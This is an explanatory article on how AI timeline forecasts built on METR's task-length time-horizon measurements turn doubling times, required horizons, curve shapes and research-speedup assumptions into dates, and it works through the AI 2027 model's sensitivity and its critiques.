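# Which assumptions drive AI timeline forecasts based on task length

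## How the length of tasks AI can complete becomes a forecast date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. One family of these forecasts, influential since 2025, is based on a single trend, the growing length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands and edit files over many steps. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Forecasters extend this curve to the length at which they think AI could do an AI company's coding or research on its own, and the date when the curve reaches that length is their forecast.

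Forecasters who start from the same measurements arrive at dates years apart. They disagree about how fast the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, whether each doubling takes less time than the last, how long a task AI must be able to complete to reach the milestone being forecast, and how much AI will speed up AI research before then.

### Measuring a time horizon

The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. A harder one, rewriting a trading simulator to run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the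 tasks and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of each task. For 21 tasks they had no human timings and estimated the length themselves.

They then gave each AI about eight attempts at every task and scored each attempt as a success or a failure. AIs fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and the researchers summarised the decline for each AI with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

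p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply p falls as t increases.

Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take people 5 minutes, 75% of those that take 15 minutes and 25% of those that take 135 minutes. A curve with h at 45 minutes and β at 1 runs through all three points, so the model has a 50% time horizon of 45 minutes, although nobody tested it on a 45-minute task. Its 80% time horizon, read from the same curve, is a little over 11 minutes. Among real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Because both horizons come from the same curve, they are not independent measurements. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) points out that a model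 that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work unattended. AIs usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks and doesn't apply to each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of the measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people whom METR timed did not know the code beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues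 gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

Estimates of each model's horizon are also uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, the results generally fell within the earlier intervals, but this is only partly reassuring because the intervals are so wide. Since May 2026, METR has marked any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable because its task suite contains too few tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would raise or lower all the models' horizons together.

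### From a horizon to a date

The forecaster starts from today's horizon at a chosen success rate. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its model is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.

The forecast then needs a growth curve, which takes two assumptions. The first is the doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. If it stays constant, growth is exponential and the trend is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. The second is whether growth is inherently superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last, even before AI has sped up any research. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argues that this is possible because an agent that has learned to plan and to break projects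 into parts needs few further skills to go from a year-long project to a much longer one.

The forecaster then picks the required horizon, the task length at which the milestone counts as reached. This length depends on the milestone, which differs among the main forecasts. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 working hours, at 50% success, because new employees begin to justify their pay after about a month and an AI able to do a month's work could write large applications or make scientific discoveries. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the superhuman coder, a much more demanding target. With 5% of its computing budget, an AI company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) drops the thirtyfold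 requirements and forecasts an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, so that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

Last, the forecaster adjusts for research speedup, the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress. With a factor of 1.5, improvements that would have taken twelve months take eight. The factor grows with the horizon, so the adjustment shortens the later part of the wait more than the earlier part.

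Four forecasts recur in the debate:

- March 2025, METR's extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues extended an exponential with a doubling time of about seven months and reached the one-month horizon around mid-2029. They discussed a bending trend and AI-assisted research in words but left both out of the calculation.
- April 2025, the AI 2027 timelines model. Lifland and Jurkovic used all four assumptions and got median dates for the superhuman coder of around 2027. They also built a second model, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds up the time needed to close the remaining gaps.
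- November 2025, a compute-based model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tied the growth of the horizon to the growth of the computing power that goes into AI research and training: if growth in compute halves, so does growth in the horizon. With OpenAI's own spending projections, the one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. They assume that compute, and never research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out a runaway speedup from AI researchers.
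- December 2025, the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project replaced its earlier timelines model with one that also tracks compute, human labour and the difficulty of finding new ideas. It extrapolates the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder needs. In a later update the AI Futures Project added forecasts anchored on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the gain in programmers' output from AI, and gave uplift the most weight.

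### Sampling from ranges

Nobody knows the doubling time or the required horizon exactly, and using a single value for each would give a date without showing how far off it could be. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore gave most of their inputs a range and used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a program many times draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the date those values imply. Half the resulting dates fall before the median, and the middle 80% form the 80% interval.

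Each run of the program draws different values and gets a different date. One run might draw a doubling time of five months and a required horizon of 4,000 hours, or two working years. Reaching that horizon from 15 minutes takes 14 doublings, or 70 months, so a run that starts in March 2025 gets there in January 2031 if growth is exponential. The program then adds time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts a little because companies have better models in-house than they have released, and shortens the wait to allow for research speeding up.

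For most inputs the draws come from a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of ratios: half the median is as likely as double the median. That suits quantities which cannot fall below zero and which people know only to within some factor. A forecaster can fix the whole distribution by naming an 80% interval, and the median is then the geometric mean of its two ends. Lifland's interval for the required horizon on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years. The median is ten years, because ten years is 120 times a month and 1,200 years is 120 times ten years. An ordinary average of the two ends would have given about 600 years. (He did not think coders plan centuries ahead. He doubted that METR's tidy tasks track real work, and allowed that an enormous horizon on them might correspond to a few months on a real project.)

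The sampling turns the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs into a spread of dates, but it adds no evidence about the inputs themselves. If an input's range is a guess, the resulting spread of dates is also a guess. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its input values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

### What it means for an assumption to dominate

An assumption can dominate a forecast either because changing it moves the median date a long way or because uncertainty about it accounts for much of the spread of dates. An input with a small effect on the date can still account for much of the spread if its range is very wide, while one with a large effect may add little if data have already narrowed its range.

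In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the horizon starts at the 39 minutes measured for OpenAI's o1 model and doubles every 218 days, so it reaches one month after eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by another 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, or the required horizon were twice as long, the date would slip by only 0.6 years, the time for one extra doubling. But the required horizon is uncertain enough to move the date by years, because the two ends of Lifland's interval for it are almost 14 doublings apart. At his median doubling time of 4.5 months, the dates they imply are about five years apart, before accounting for any research speedup.

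The researchers also tested how much the one-month date varied with each source of error, such as the choice of tasks, the choice of AI models or noise in the human timings. They took one source at a time, perturbed the data 10,000 times and plotted the resulting dates. Their 80% interval for the date was only about two years wide. However, they warn that most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work. The model doesn't include these uncertainties, so the analysis can't rank them against the others.

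METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a third design, which combines parts of both. Its model, built by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out the time horizon. Kwa held one parameter at a series of values, sampled the others from their ranges, and recorded the median date each time. This shows how far the date moves across that parameter's plausible range without fixing the other parameters at a single guess. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call for similar sensitivity analyses of all influential timeline models.

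Both the doubling time and the shape of the growth curve are uncertain. Measurements of more models should help settle whether the doubling time is four months or seven. Whether growth is exponential or superexponential is harder to settle, because a plain exponential and a gently accelerating curve can fit the same past data and separate only later. Kwa and colleagues kept to the exponential partly because a more flexible curve, fitted to 12 frontier models, would probably follow the noise. Lifland chose the curve at random in each run, with a 45% probability of exponential growth, 45% of a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% of a curve that slows. His median therefore depends on those probabilities as well as on the ranges for the other inputs.

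The AI Futures Model represents the shape of the trend with one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. According to METR's note on limitations, changing this parameter alone can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate it from. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's forecasters, switched his own version to a plain exponential and left everything else alone, the automated coder arrived five years later, in 2034. But he was unsure that he should leave everything else alone, because a different curve would change what he takes a long horizon to mean, and therefore the horizon he would require for an automated coder. This kind of rerun, called an ablation, changes only the curve and keeps the required horizon that the forecaster chose with the original curve in mind.

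## What the arithmetic shows about each assumption

The time-horizon half of the AI 2027 timelines model is simple enough to work through on a calculator. Using the central value of each input gives a single date instead of the spread that sampling produces, but it makes it possible to see how far the date moves when one input changes, and how much that movement depends on the other inputs. The table lists the inputs that Lifland and Jurkovic chose in April 2025, with 80% intervals in square brackets. The waits and dates below are calculated from those inputs, and the two forecasters did not publish them.

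| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months [2.5, 9] | 4.5 months [2.5, 9] |
| Required horizon | 10 work-years [1 month, 1,200 years] | 1.5 work-months [16 hours, 4,000 hours] |
| Chance of exponential, superexponential and slowing growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Change in each successive doubling time, if growth is not exponential | 10% shorter or 10% longer | 10% shorter or 10% longer |
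| Speedup of algorithmic progress when the superhuman coder arrives | 8.5 [2.5, 40] | 5.5 [2, 20] |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months [0.5, 30] | 4 months [0.5, 30] |
| Lead of in-house models over released ones | 1.2 months [0.25, 6] | 1.2 months [0.25, 6] |

The two forecasters differ most on the required horizon. Jurkovic set his much lower because he expected AI with even a one-month horizon to automate large parts of AI research. Both forecasters count in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year, so ten work-years is 20,000 hours and 1.5 work-months is about 250. Reading ten years as 87,600 calendar hours would add two doublings, or almost ten months, to Lifland's forecast.

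The central doubling time is also slightly too low. A lognormal distribution with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months has a median of 4.7 months, not 4.5. Using 4.7 would lengthen all the waits by about 5%.

### If the doubling time stays constant

With exponential growth, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to come:

T = D × log2(R / H)

D is the doubling time, R is the required horizon and H is the current horizon. Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours is 1,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, so reaching it takes 10.0 doublings. Lifland's threshold of 20,000 hours is 80,000 times the starting horizon and takes 16.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months, in December 2028, and Lifland's after 73 months, in April 2031.

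The thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but the dates differ by only 28 months because the wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold, and a factor of 80 adds only 6.3 doublings. The wait is directly proportional to the doubling time. At 2.5 months per doubling, the fast end of the interval, the waits for the two thresholds are 25 and 41 months. At the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, they are 70 and 114 months, and at nine months they are 90 and 147. These waits give dates from April 2027 to June 2037.

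If growth is exponential, the doubling time moves the forecast date 1.7 to 1.8 times as far as the required horizon does. With Lifland's inputs, moving the doubling time from one end of its interval to the other shifts the date by 106 months, and doing the same with the required horizon shifts it by 62. With Jurkovic's inputs, the shifts are 65 and 36 months. The doubling time has the larger effect even though its interval is proportionally much narrower. Its upper end, nine months, is 3.6 times its lower end of 2.5 months, while the upper end of Lifland's interval for the required horizon is 15,000 times the lower end.

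The starting horizon matters much less. Lifland and Jurkovic gave it no range, but halving or doubling it would move the date by only 4.5 months.

### If each doubling takes less time than the last

On the superexponential curve in the April model, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third a little over 3.6. The tenth takes 1.7 months, and the sixteenth less than one. These times form a geometric series. With r for the ratio of each term to the last and n for the number of doublings, the wait is

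T = D + Dr + Dr² + … = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

For r = 0.9 this becomes 10D × (1 − 0.9^n). The ten doublings to Jurkovic's threshold now take 29 months and the 16.3 to Lifland's take 37, which puts the dates in August 2027 and April 2028. The gap between the two dates shrinks from 28 months to 8, even though the required horizons are unchanged.

| Doubling time at the start | Exponential, to 1.5 work-months | Exponential, to 10 work-years | Superexponential, to 1.5 work-months | Superexponential, to 10 work-years | Superexponential, to an infinite horizon |
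|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 25 | 41 | 16 | 21 | 25 |
| 4.5 months | 45 | 73 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 7 months | 70 | 114 | 46 | 57 | 70 |
| 9 months | 90 | 147 | 59 | 74 | 90 |

(Waits in months from March 2025, before any research speedup.)

On the superexponential curve, the dates for different thresholds fall close together because the doublings that separate them come last, when each doubling takes the least time. If Lifland raised his requirement from ten work-years to twenty, his date would be 4.5 months later on the exponential curve but only about 0.8 months later on the superexponential one. His whole interval for the requirement, from one month to 1,200 years, covers only 13 months of dates on the superexponential curve, so someone sure of that curve could be very unsure what task length a superhuman coder requires and still predict the date to within about a year.

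The effect of the trend's shape also depends on how high the forecaster sets the threshold. Switching from the exponential to the superexponential curve brings Jurkovic's date forward by 16 months and Lifland's by 36, because Lifland's forecast includes more late doublings, which the superexponential curve shortens.

Slowing growth widens the gap between the dates at which the two thresholds are reached. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last (r = 1.1), the same formula gives 71 months for Jurkovic's threshold and 168 for Lifland's, a difference of about eight years. Both forecasters gave slowing growth only a 10% chance, so it has little effect on their medians, but it produces many of their latest dates.

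The superexponential curve has another property, which the last column of the table records. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the wait approaches 10D, but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving the formula for the horizon after t months gives

H(t) = H × (1 − t / 10D)^(−6.58)

where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. In December 2028 the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. After that the formula has no meaningful value.

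10D depends on neither the required horizon nor the starting one. Starting the curve at a microsecond instead of 15 minutes, a horizon almost a billion times shorter, would delay its arrival at ten work-years by less than eight months. Lifland responds to this kind of example in a clarification added to the forecast, saying that the probability of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon. He thinks the case for it is weaker at short horizons, so anyone who starts the model much lower should also give the curve less weight. That is a fair reply to the microsecond example, but a weaker defense of the forecast itself, which gives the curve a 45% probability when starting from 15 minutes.

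In a lognormal distribution with Lifland's interval, 68% of the doubling times are shorter than six months, and for each of these the superexponential curve becomes infinite within five years. Since each run has a 45% chance of drawing that curve, about 31% of his runs pass any required horizon by March 2030, even before research speedup is included. Time to make the AI fast and cheap would push some of them later. Widening the required horizon to 1,200 years made hardly any difference to these runs.

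Lifland and Jurkovic did not claim that the horizon would become infinite. They point out that METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people, so the horizon stays finite as long as success becomes rarer on longer tasks. A forecast only needs the curve to hold up to the required horizon. But a required horizon of ten work-years is well up the steep part of the curve, where a slightly different superexponential curve would give noticeably different dates.

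The April model assumed that each doubling of the task horizon takes 10% less time than the last, and held that figure fixed. At 10%, the horizon reaches ten work-years after 37 months and becomes infinite after 45. At 5%, those times grow to 51 and 90 months, and at 15% they shrink to 28 and 30. The gap between the two forecasters' thresholds is 15 months at 5% and 4 months at 15%.

### Adding research speedup

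The waits so far assume that AI research continues at its 2024 pace. In the model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms. Let x be the share of the path already covered, from 0 at the start to 1 when the superhuman coder arrives. The pace of algorithmic progress rises exponentially along the path:

a(x) = a0 × (a1 / a0)^x

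Here a0 is the pace at the start, 1.1 times that of 2024, and a1 is the pace at the end, 8.5 for Lifland. The computing half stays at 1, so the overall pace is the average, (1 + a(x)) / 2. It begins at 1.05, passes 2.0 halfway along and ends at 4.75. Dividing each small step of the path by the pace at that point, and adding up the steps, gives the fraction of the original wait that remains:

∫ 2 / (1 + a(x)) dx, from x = 0 to 1, = 2 × [1 − ln((1 + a1) / (1 + a0)) / ln(a1 / a0)]

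With Lifland's figures this comes to 0.52, so his 73 months on the exponential curve become 38. Most of the saving comes late: the first half of the path takes 26 months and the second half 12. Jurkovic's final speedup of 5.5 leaves 60% of the wait, which cuts his 45 months to 27. (These figures follow the program as it ran in April 2025. It contained a coding error, and the calculation that the forecasters had intended would have left Lifland with 65% of his wait.)

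The fraction does not depend on the length of the path, so a given final speedup shortens short and long forecasts by the same proportion. This is because the model ties the speedup to the share of the path covered rather than to what the AI can do. When the horizon reaches 250 hours on the exponential curve, Jurkovic's run is finished and its algorithms are improving 5.5 times as fast as in 2024. At the same horizon, Lifland's run is 61% complete and the speedup is only 3.8. A higher required horizon therefore adds doublings and also delays the speedup from AI.

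The last two inputs are small. Making the AI fast and cheap adds four months before the speedup applies, and the lead of in-house models subtracts 1.2 months at the end. With both included, Lifland's central values give June 2028 on the exponential curve and November 2026 on the superexponential one. In April 2025, his simulation produced a median between the two, August 2027, which reflects the nearly equal weight he gave the two curves.

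Once the speedup is included, the assumptions can be compared on one scale. In the next table, one of Lifland's inputs at a time varies across its 80% interval while the rest stay at their central values.

| Input moved across its interval | Shift in the date, exponential growth | Shift in the date, superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months | 55 months | 28 months |
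| Required horizon, 1 month to 1,200 years | 33 months | 7 months |
| Final research speedup, 2.5 to 40 | 32 months | 17 months |

The doubling time moves the forecast date the most, whether growth is exponential or superexponential. The required horizon and the research speedup move the date by about the same amount if growth is exponential, but on the superexponential curve the speedup moves it about two and a half times as far as the required horizon does.

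Lifland gave the shape of the trend probabilities rather than an interval, so it doesn't fit well in such a table. Switching from exponential to superexponential growth makes his date 19 months earlier, a smaller change than any in the middle column. Switching from exponential to slowing growth makes it 49 months later. Going from the fastest shape to the slowest therefore moves the date further than the doubling time does, but nearly three quarters of that movement comes from slowing growth, to which he gave a 10% chance. The shape also affects how much the other inputs matter, which changing one input at a time cannot show.

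### Starting again from 2026

The relative importance of these assumptions changes as AI improves. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand report from Blockchain.News, gives the model's 80% horizon as more than three hours. From a starting point of 3.1 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is 6.3 doublings away and Lifland's is 12.7. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, exponential growth reaches Jurkovic's threshold in autumn 2028 and Lifland's in February 2031.

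Both dates are only two or three months earlier than the ones computed from March 2025. Over the next 14 months, the horizon doubled 3.6 times, or about once every 3.9 months, a little faster than the forecasters' central value. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks during that time. This growth provides almost no evidence about whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. Starting from 15 minutes, the superexponential curve reaches 3.1 hours after 14 months and the exponential one after 16, a difference too small for measurements this imprecise to detect, although the curves are three years apart by the time they reach ten work-years.

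The choice of required horizon now matters more to the forecasts. Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds are still 6.3 doublings apart, because the measurements have no bearing on that disagreement. Those doublings made up 39% of the remaining path to Lifland's threshold in March 2025, and they now make up half. If the horizon reaches 250 hours, it will have met Jurkovic's threshold, and only those 6.3 doublings will remain before it meets Lifland's.

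Uncertainty about the doubling time, in contrast, matters less as fewer doublings remain. Starting from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, and without research speedup, moving the doubling time across its interval shifts Lifland's exponential date by 82 months, down from 106. Moving the required horizon across his interval still shifts the date by 62 months. If neither interval changes, the two shifts will be equal when the 80% horizon reaches about 26 hours. That is three more doublings, which at 4.5 months each would take until the summer of 2027. Better data on the doubling time would make the shifts equal sooner.

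The starting point is becoming less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. This has a modest effect on the forecast date. If the true horizon were a quarter of the measured one, exponential growth would make up the difference in nine months, a third of the time that separates Lifland's threshold from Jurkovic's.

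## What happened when assumptions were switched off in the AI 2027 model

The calculations so far used one value for each input. Anyone with the forecast's code can also remove an assumption, or set it to an absurd value, and see how the whole spread of dates changes. Lifland and several critics did this with the AI 2027 timelines model in the months after its April 2025 publication. Their tests showed which assumptions produced the early dates, and one critic's check led to the discovery of a coding error that had shifted the dates by nine months.

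### The two methods

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the superhuman coder in two ways. The first, time-horizon extension, is calculated above. The second, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. Each task is scored on a numerical scale instead of pass or fail. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average.

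The forecasters estimated when RE-Bench would saturate by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and got 2026. But the simulation doesn't use this curve. It uses intervals that the forecasters entered themselves, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed this out in a June 2025 critique. In their reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters conceded that the write-up was unclear about this and mostly agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose.

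An AI that saturates RE-Bench is still far from a superhuman coder, because the benchmark's tasks are short and self-contained and come with a score to aim at. The forecasters therefore listed the skills it would still lack and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

| Gap to cross after saturation | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
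|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 [2, 144] | 16 [1, 125] | 12.7 [1.7, 48] |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 [0.5, 18] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 11 [2.4, 33.9] |
| Vague goals and no tests to check against | 6 [0.8, 45] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 18.3 [1.7, 58] |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 [0.5, 4] | 1.2 [0.5, 3] | 2 [0.7, 5.3] |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 [0.5, 6] | 0.4 [0.1, 2] | 2.4 [0.5, 4.7] |
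| Cost and speed | 6.9 [1, 48] | 6 [1, 36] | 13.5 [4.5, 36] |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 [1, 30] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 14.7 [2, 58.8] |

(Months of progress at the 2024 pace: medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.)

The medians add up to 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Most of FutureSearch's extra time comes from skills that benchmarks hardly test, especially working without feedback. AI agents on RE-Bench consulted the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts, although FutureSearch expected agents to rely on it much less by then. These estimates are mostly judgment, and only those for the first gap and for cost and speed have much data behind them.

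How the time horizon grows matters much less in this method. The horizon has to rise only from about 2.7 hours at saturation to about 90 hours (the geometric means of Lifland's intervals), which takes five doublings instead of sixteen. At the three months per doubling that the forecasters expected by then, five doublings take 15 months if growth is exponential and 12 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the time-horizon method, the same change shortened Lifland's estimate by 36 months.

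Both methods let AI speed up research along the way. Both also halve the growth of compute and the human contribution to better algorithms from around 2029, when the forecasters expected investment and the supply of human researchers to grow more slowly. This slowdown has little to do with time horizons, but it affects nearly every test described below, because any change that pushes a run past 2029 also exposes it to the slowdown.

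| Superhuman coder: median and 80% interval | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, time-horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) |
| Lifland, benchmarks-and-gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) |
| Jurkovic, time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Jurkovic, benchmarks-and-gaps | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | |
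| FutureSearch, benchmarks-and-gaps | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | |

The May revision was Lifland's alone. He gives significantly more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which accounts for missing skills explicitly rather than by requiring a very high horizon. In April, after considering factors that both models left out, Lifland put his median at 2030 and Jurkovic put his at 2028.

In Lifland's results, the most likely year comes well before the median. For time-horizon extension, it was 2026 in the April results and 2027 in the May results. The distributions rise steeply and then have a tail that runs for decades, so a change to the model can move the median by years and leave the most likely year almost the same. Several of the arguments about the model arose because one side was looking at the most likely year and the other at the median.

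### What the May revision changed

Lifland credits the changes he made in May to Peter Johnson, a critic who had examined the code. Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each change and reported how far the median moved.

| Change to the model | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth phased in as the horizon rises | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
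| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | no change | 4 months later |
| New schedule for growth in compute | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast the doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |

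The overall delay was 18 months in the time-horizon-extension model and 15 months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The rows add up to 21 and 13 months instead, because the changes interact and each estimate is only accurate to within a month or two.

The largest change in May was to how much a research speedup accelerates algorithmic progress. In the April model, AI that made research five times as productive made algorithms improve five times as fast. In May, Lifland assumed that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress. If the first step takes one unit of effort, the next takes two and the one after that four, so some of the extra effort from AI only keeps progress from slowing. This assumption received far less public attention than the superexponential curve, but changing it moved the time-horizon method's median more than twice as far as any other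 change in May.

In April, 45% of Lifland's runs were superexponential from the first day. In May only 25% were, and the chance of becoming superexponential later rose with the time horizon. By titotal's reading of the new code, about 90% of runs eventually become superexponential. Most runs therefore still get the faster growth when it saves the most time, which helps explain why the change delayed the forecast by only five months. The benchmarks-and-gaps forecast moved slightly earlier because that model starts extrapolating at a higher horizon, where the new schedule makes superexponential growth more likely than the old one did.

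Lifland had fixed the rate at which doublings shorten at exactly 10%, a value for which he had little evidence. Giving it a range moved the median by only one month, because the range extends both ways from 10% and so makes some runs earlier and others later. Changing the rate itself has a much larger effect, since a rate of 5% instead of 10% delays the central path by 14 months. The table of changes measures only the effect of adding uncertainty about the rate, so it understates how much the forecast depends on the rate's value.

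### Removing superexponential growth and research speedups

In May, Lifland ran the model without inherent superexponential growth, without research speedups, and without either. In a separate test, he made every run start on the superexponential curve. He published the results as charts and concluded that inherent superexponential growth matters much more in the time-horizon-extension version of the model than in the benchmarks-and-gaps version, while research speedups are important in both.

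In a comment replying to titotal, he wrote that the May models gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Without inherent superexponential growth, the chance was significantly lower but still above 10%. The model can therefore produce a very early date without the disputed curve if the doubling time is short and the research speedup is strong.

Readers can remove the same assumptions by hand, using Lifland's central values from April and the formulas given earlier, and leaving out the 2029 slowdown.

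| | With research speedup | Without research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential growth | 20 months (November 2026) | 40 months (July 2028) |
| Exponential growth | 39 months (June 2028) | 76 months (July 2031) |

(Waits from March 2025, with the speedup as the April program calculated it.)

Removing either source of acceleration delays the superhuman coder by 19 or 20 months. Removing both delays it by 56 months, much more than the sum of the two separate delays. Each source cuts the wait roughly in half, so it saves fewer months when the other has already shortened the wait. Removing the curve therefore adds about a year and a half if the model includes speedups, and three years if it doesn't.

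The 2029 slowdown widens the differences further. Three of the four central paths finish before it begins. The fourth, exponential growth without speedup, still has more than two years to go when the pace halves, so its date moves from 2031 to about 2034.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

Reddit user mambo-12345 tried a more extreme test on the April model, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The forecast's peak stayed in mid-2026, but its median moved to 2035. In a comment thread with Lifland, Johnson argued, based on tests like this, that the model was almost completely insensitive to what AI could currently do.

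Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, which adds 36 doublings to the path. If growth is exponential, these doublings take another 13 years at Lifland's central doubling time, or seven with the research speedup included. On the superexponential curve they take eight months, or four with the speedup, because an unlimited number of doublings fits into 45 months. The peak of the forecast consists mainly of superexponential runs, so it hardly moved. But those runs make up only 45% of all runs, so the median falls among the fastest exponential runs, which moved by years.

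Lifland first objected that medians of 2027 and 2035 were very different results, which is a fair answer to the claim of near-total insensitivity. Another commenter suggested that a model could be poor in its tails and still have a reasonable median. Johnson replied that the median was the main problem, because 45% of the runs were bound to finish within a few years whatever the starting point, and the remaining runs could do little to move it. Lifland then changed his mind about very low starting points, agreeing that the model behaved unreasonably there and saying that he had in effect hard-coded his view of the curve to the horizon of early 2025. He later clarified that the probability of superexponential growth should fall if the starting horizon does. That clarification and the schedule he introduced in May both follow from this exchange.

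The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also argues that if the doubling time depends on the horizon, a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time at 15 minutes stays the same. For a start at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would have to take about 16 years, and the horizon would take almost 160 years to reach 15 minutes. With this correction, the test no longer produces an early date. But the superexponential runs still depend on the claim that doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes and that each later doubling will be 10% shorter than the last.

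### How much the speedups matter

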